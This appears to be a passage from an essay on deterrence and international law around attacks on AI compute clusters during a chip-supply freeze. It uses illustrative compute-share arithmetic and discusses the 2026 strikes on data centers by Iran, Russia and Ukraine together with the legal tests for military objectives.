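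Dispersal and hardening have a similar effect. Suppose B has spread out and buried its chips so well that A can reach only 10 of its 50 units, while 40 of A's 100 are still exposed. If B attacks and A retaliates as fully as it can, A is left with 60 units and B with 40. B's share has risen 7 points to 40%. Protecting one side's chips can therefore encourage that side to attack, because it weakens the other's retaliation.

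Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against hardening AI projects, but their reason is that a rival could see it as a drastic escalation. Mazarr instead recommends that states disperse, conceal and harden their AI systems and promise not to attack each other's. He argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making American AI more resilient.

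Mazarr's advice fits a freeze better than leaving clusters exposed does. Exposure is meant to show a rival that nobody is preparing a bid for dominance, but in a freeze the rival might attack the cluster anyway, and its owner couldn't replace it. Protection is still dangerous while only one state has it. Once both have protected their chips, neither would have much reason to attack first. If each could destroy only 10 of the other's units, B's attack would raise its share from 33% to 36%, and A's reply would reduce it to 31%.

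### Escalation between nuclear powers

The retaliation that would best deter B is also the hardest to carry out covertly. To destroy 40 units that way, A would have to do several times as much proportional damage as Stuxnet did at Natanz. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that even countries with the best hackers have rarely managed very damaging cyberattacks during wars. A would probably have to use missiles instead, against a country that might have nuclear weapons.

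Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM has the same problem. Developers will probably improve their security, partly by using AI to find and fix weaknesses in their software. If their projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, states could uphold MAIM only by threatening missile strikes. A state might then fire at a data center because it wrongly believed that a rival was training its best model there. Someone in the chain of command might also not know or accept the rules, which nearly led to disaster in the Cuban missile crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't conclude that deterrence is always worse than the alternative, since an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war.

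Hardening could also have this effect in a freeze. If an owner closes off the covert routes, a determined rival must choose between attacking openly and not attacking. Most states would presumably not attack, because doing so openly is so dangerous. But a state that feared falling permanently behind might.

Even a small chance of nuclear war could outweigh the gain from destroying chips. Suppose B considers a nuclear war as bad as losing $100 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration. A 0.6% chance of war would then cancel the $600 billion B could gain from an unanswered attack. If A valued compute share and feared war the same way B does, it could gain about $1.6 trillion by destroying 40 of B's units in reply, so it would accept a risk of up to 1.6%. If both put the risk from any open strike at 1%, the arrangement would be stable, because B wouldn't attack and A would retaliate if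 it did. If both put the risk at 2%, neither would strike openly, and B might try a smaller attack, expecting A not to retaliate.

Covert attacks fall into that gap. If B destroyed 11.5 units in a way that looked like an accident, it might judge the risk of nuclear war to be close to zero. A would then have to choose between a covert reply of similar size and an open one that its allies might see as starting the conflict. The threat of war can therefore deter the most damaging attacks without preventing a slow campaign of sabotage, whose losses add up because nobody can replace the chips.

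### What Russia and Ukraine did

The clearest recent example of retaliation against data centers came in autumn 2026. Ukraine started hitting Yandex's data centers about two weeks after Russia began its September strikes on Ukrainian ones. According to an official familiar with the operation, Ukraine wanted to show that it could respond in kind.

The possibility of such retaliation hadn't deterred Russia. Yandex had rehearsed for losing only one data center, so at least one likely victim had not expected retaliation on that scale, and the Kremlin may not have either. Russia attacked even though it had more to lose if both sides destroyed each other's data centers. Many Ukrainian services could move abroad, while Russian firms had to stay in the country and couldn't legally replace their AI chips.

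Russia's nuclear weapons didn't stop Ukraine from retaliating, and America's didn't stop Iran from bombing Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, although those were outside the United States. Both attackers apparently thought a nuclear response to the loss of a data center was too extreme to be credible. During a freeze, the threat of a nuclear response might be just as hard to believe if a country lost one cluster, but less so if it lost 40% of its AI chips.

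Both sets of attacks took place during wars already under way, when hitting one more target added little to the danger. Two nuclear powers at peace would have much more to lose by attacking, and Delaney notes that no nuclear-armed rivals have yet fought a major war directly against each other. He also lists the taboo on bombing a rival's civilian AI projects as one reason China might hold back, but that taboo is probably weaker now that armies have bombed commercial data centers in two wars.

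## Would an AI cluster be a lawful target?

Two bodies of international law apply to an attack on an AI cluster. One governs when a state may use force at all, and the other governs what it may attack once fighting has begun, so an attack can comply with one and still break the other.

### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself if an armed attack occurs, and the Security Council can also authorize force. Neither exception covers an attack meant only to gain a larger share of compute. A rival that buys chips, trains models or refuses to export chips has not made an armed attack, however threatening its lead may look.

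Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, and some governments interpret "imminent" broadly. But the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor, which Israel had defended as protection against a future bomb. If B attacked A's clusters during a freeze, its case would be weaker than Israel's because it couldn't point to any particular weapon.

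The second body of law, the law of armed conflict, binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. B couldn't escape it by attacking in peacetime, because a missile strike on A's territory would start an armed conflict. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Iran's bombardment of the UAE and Bahrain started an armed conflict in this way. B would likewise risk starting an armed conflict with a third country if it bombed accelerators that A rented there.

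### What counts as a military objective

Armed forces may attack only military objectives. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions:

1. The object makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

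Every other object is civilian. Russia and Ukraine have joined the Protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran haven't, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

"Use" refers to what an object does now, and "purpose" to what the enemy is expected to do with it later. The first condition is fairly easy to meet. The second is stricter, because a "definite" advantage can't be hypothetical or speculative. Under the US Defense Department's manual, however, it needn't be immediate. On the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts that an object qualifies must treat it as civilian.

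### A cluster that runs military systems

The easiest case is a cluster that an army uses in its operations, which would normally be a lawful target. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes, for example, that Ukraine's Delta battlefield system runs on a public cloud and that Amazon hosts Maven, Palantir's software for the US military. But a contract between a cluster's owner and an army isn't enough, because the site itself must serve the army or be about to do so. A data center that stores only the personnel records of civilian staff such as park rangers wouldn't qualify, according to Just Security.

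According to Just Security, a cluster that is training or updating a military model is also a lawful target, but one that only trained such a model in the past is not. The distinction makes military sense because copies of the finished model would survive the cluster's destruction.

### A mixed commercial cloud

The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) points out that the law has no "dual-use" category, though people often use the term for sites with both military and civilian customers. An object is either military or civilian, so military work in one part of a data center can make the whole building a lawful target.

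The rule of proportionality then forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as using a weapon that does less damage. If an army's data is backed up elsewhere, destroying one copy gains the attacker little and so justifies less civilian harm.

States disagree about which harm to count against an attack. Suppose a site holds 14 units of compute and the army uses one. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as entirely military if the army uses part of it, so they would ignore the loss of the other 13 units and count only harm to people and to other property. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the Geneva Conventions, would also count the loss of the civilian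 servers. The disagreement would matter more in a freeze, when nobody could replace those 13 units.

On both views, an attacker must consider foreseeable indirect injuries and deaths, such as those caused when hospitals lose essential software. Inconvenience doesn't count, and lawyers haven't settled whether a loss of service or data counts by itself. The effects are also hard to foresee because owners seldom reveal which services a site hosts. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) cites a 2021 fire at one French data center that took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. In a freeze, a hospital that lost its servers might find none to rent, which would make harm to patients easier to foresee.

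SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that data centers shouldn't be lawful targets at all. That would settle these disputes, but it is hard to reconcile with the current definition, which has no exception for data centers.

### A cluster destroyed for long-term advantage

Suppose A and B are at war, and B destroys a large cluster that A's army doesn't use, solely to raise its own share of compute for the rest of the freeze. B could make three arguments that the advantage is definite.

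According to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* (2026), the military advantage B expects from an attack can be strategic and build up gradually, as long as the expectation is reasonable. A freeze on chip supply removes one source of doubt about that advantage, because A couldn't replace the chips it lost.

B could also rely on the cluster's "purpose" to justify an attack. US Navy guidance says that civilian runways can become military objectives once the enemy's military runways are unusable. If B had destroyed A's military clusters, it might expect A to commandeer civilian ones. An attacker might cite evidence such as Russia's November decree reserving data center capacity for the state.

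Armies use commercial models. Just Security mentions reports that American forces kept using Anthropic's Claude during the war with Iran. B could therefore argue that a cluster training A's next commercial model is being used to build a future military tool.

The case against B is that a larger compute share isn't in itself a military advantage. The cluster would have to produce a better model, A's army would have to adopt it, the model would have to help in combat, and the war would have to last long enough for the help to matter. If each step were 70% likely, the chance of all four would be 24%. The law sets no numerical threshold, but the ICRC's commentary rules out attacks that offer only potential or indeterminate advantages. A former general counsel of the US Defense Department argued that each extra step makes an advantage less likely to be definite.

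The United States interprets "military action" more broadly than most states, to include an enemy's ability to sustain a war. Critics argue that almost any economic activity could then be a target. Casey Biggerstaff, a US Army lawyer who teaches at West Point and wrote the Lieber Institute's article on oil, replies that the American view still requires a traceable link between each object and military operations. He thinks an attack based solely on an object's importance to the national economy would probably be unlawful.

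Russian oil may have such a link, because Ukraine's security service says oil extraction and refining supply about 90% of Russia's defense budget. No army depends nearly as much on AI companies' revenue.

B also couldn't treat all of A's compute as a single target. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* criticizes Ukraine's strikes on the warehouses of Wildberries, a Russian online retailer, for treating the buildings as one target because they share an owner. Whether each building is a lawful target depends on how it is used, so B would need a military reason to strike each cluster.

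The attack would therefore probably be unlawful even on the American view, unless B had good evidence that A's army was about to use that particular cluster. A freeze makes the loss last longer, but it doesn't connect the cluster to military operations.

### The defender's duty to separate military work

A state at war must take feasible steps to protect its own civilians from attacks. Just Security lists three for data centers:

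- The army can use its own, as South Korea's does.
- It can use commercial providers but keep its work physically separate, for example in the self-contained modules that Amazon makes for the US military.
- If it has to share a site, it can avoid those that serve hospitals or banks.

Some governments, including Israel's, say that commercial clouds give them computing power they couldn't otherwise get. That argument would be stronger in a freeze, when an army couldn't buy its own accelerators.

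Keeping military computing separate from civilian computing can conflict with dispersing it. Suppose A has spread its 100 units over 100 sites and its army needs five units. If the army takes over five whole sites, B has five lawful targets, but if it uses 5% of every site, B may have 100. The second arrangement makes the military work harder to destroy but exposes all of A's civilian computing. Commandeering civilian machines after an attack would have a similar effect. Even if A neglected its duty to separate the two, B would still have to weigh the harm to A's civilians.

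Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) point out in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face in a war. Most of the large AI data centers under construction in the United States are near cities.

### How the attackers of 2026 justified themselves

*Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes the March strikes on Amazon as the first documented case of an attacker deliberately targeting commercial data centers in a military operation. The table compares the reasons for these and later attacks with the legal test.

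| Reason | Source | Would it meet the test if true? |
|---|---|---|
| To find out how the sites supported the enemy | Iranian media, March | No, because the attacker must know first |
| Amazon serves American military intelligence | Iran's Revolutionary Guard, July | Only if the sites it hit did this work |
| The sites handled data for Ukraine's army and military intelligence | Russia | Probably |
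| To disrupt Russian military planning and communications | Reports on Ukraine's strikes | Probably, if the sites supported them |
| To show that Ukraine could respond in kind | An official familiar with the operation | No, because retaliation doesn't make an object military |

*In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports Iran's March statement as a claim that the sites supported the enemy. That would be a relevant legal argument, whereas attacking to find out whether they did would amount to admitting that Iran didn't know.

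Just Security found no public evidence that any army used the sites. American rules generally keep military data in the United States or on its bases, so a Gulf site was more likely to run AI for urgent operations, if it did any military work at all. Just Security concludes that the strikes were illegal if the sites had no current or almost certain future military use, but that there is too little public information to say definitively.

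Russia's Defense Ministry said that two data centers in Kyiv processed and transmitted information for the Ukrainian army, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* reports that the ministry also said military intelligence used a third. Ukraine's foreign minister replied that data centers transmit warnings of missile attacks and aren't military targets.

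Both sides could be right about what the sites do. If they are, the sites might be military objectives, but Russia would have to take into account the people who could die without warnings. A retired Russian colonel told Sputnik that the strikes were also meant to disrupt the economy, which wouldn't justify them by itself.

Joseph Jarnacki of RUSI, a British defense institute, told Politico that strikes like Ukraine's on Russian data centers probably violate the law of armed conflict, according to Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* reports that Zelensky welcomed the strikes' supposed effect on Russian bots, but that Kubo Mačák, an expert on this law, said hosting bots or propaganda accounts doesn't by itself make a data center a lawful target. Storing military intelligence or running military AI could make it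 one.

Ivan Kyrychevskyi, a Ukrainian soldier and weapons expert, made a better argument to Finance.ua, which is that Russia's arms industry needs cloud services for production. Ukraine would still have to show that the sites it hit provided those services.

*Data Centers as Military Objectives*, by the law professors Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), examines both countries' justifications. The pro-Russian outlet ANNA News says they found that Ukraine's strikes may be unlawful because Ukraine hasn't shown that the targets had any military use. ANNA News may have reported only part of their conclusions.

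Sberbank's AI hub was still under construction when Ukraine targeted it, so it could qualify as a lawful target only through its expected future use or its location. The machine-tool factory at Sasovo supplies defense companies and was probably a lawful target. If Ukraine's drones were aimed at the factory, the legality of the damage to Yandex's computers would depend on proportionality.

Ukraine also can't rely on Russia's earlier strikes as a legal excuse. Article 52(1) of the Protocol forbids attacks on civilian objects even as reprisals, and a July 2026 article in Just Security describes the rule as customary law. The rule would limit the retaliation that could deter an attack during a freeze. A could lawfully destroy 40 of B's units only if the clusters it hit were military objectives.

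### Sabotage in peacetime

Sabotage that physically destroys part of a foreign cluster would normally break Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, even if nobody could prove who did it. But the victim may not have the right to respond with force. In a case that Nicaragua won against the United States in 1986, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, count as armed attacks that justify self-defense. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right of self-defense against any illegal use of force.

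Cyber sabotage raises the same question. The *Tallinn Manual*, in which international lawyers applied existing law to cyber operations, compares an operation's effects with those of physical force. The lawyers agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, but only some thought it was an armed attack.

Malware that ruined 11.5 of A's 100 units, about $6 billion of chips at the prices used earlier, would very probably be a use of force and might well be an armed attack. Malware that only halted work for a day would be much harder to classify, but it might still break weaker rules against interfering in another state's affairs.

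If the damage fell short of an armed attack, A could take countermeasures, such as suspending its obligations under a trade agreement, but in the court's view it couldn't use force. The law is unsettled on whether several small attacks can add up to an armed attack, which would matter in a freeze because the losses accumulate.

A would also need evidence that B was responsible. In 2003 the same court found that the United States hadn't proved Iran's responsibility for a missile that hit a tanker, so it couldn't rely on that attack to claim self-defense. Delay would also weaken A's claim, because self-defense must be necessary to stop or repel an attack. If A took two years to identify B, an open strike would look like punishment, which the Charter doesn't permit.

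Peacetime saboteurs also risk prison, as the Nord Stream trial shows. Soldiers at war normally can't be prosecuted for hitting a lawful target if they follow the laws of war.

### Did the law restrain the attackers of 2026?

The law didn't prevent attacks on commercial data centers in two wars, and the attackers published little evidence of military use. It may have prevented other strikes that we don't know about, since armed forces rarely announce the targets that their lawyers reject. Iran, Russia and Ukraine all justified their attacks at least partly by citing military uses, which suggests that they wanted the attacks to look lawful. But an attacker can easily claim military use when outsiders can't check who uses a data center.

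The legal test also doesn't depend on an attacker's private motives. In a war, B could improve its compute share by attacking clusters that run military systems. As long as the military advantage was real and the civilian harm wasn't excessive, B's interest in AI wouldn't make the attack illegal. The more armies rely on commercial clouds, the more clusters B could lawfully hit. In peacetime, the Charter would forbid the attack whatever the cluster was doing.
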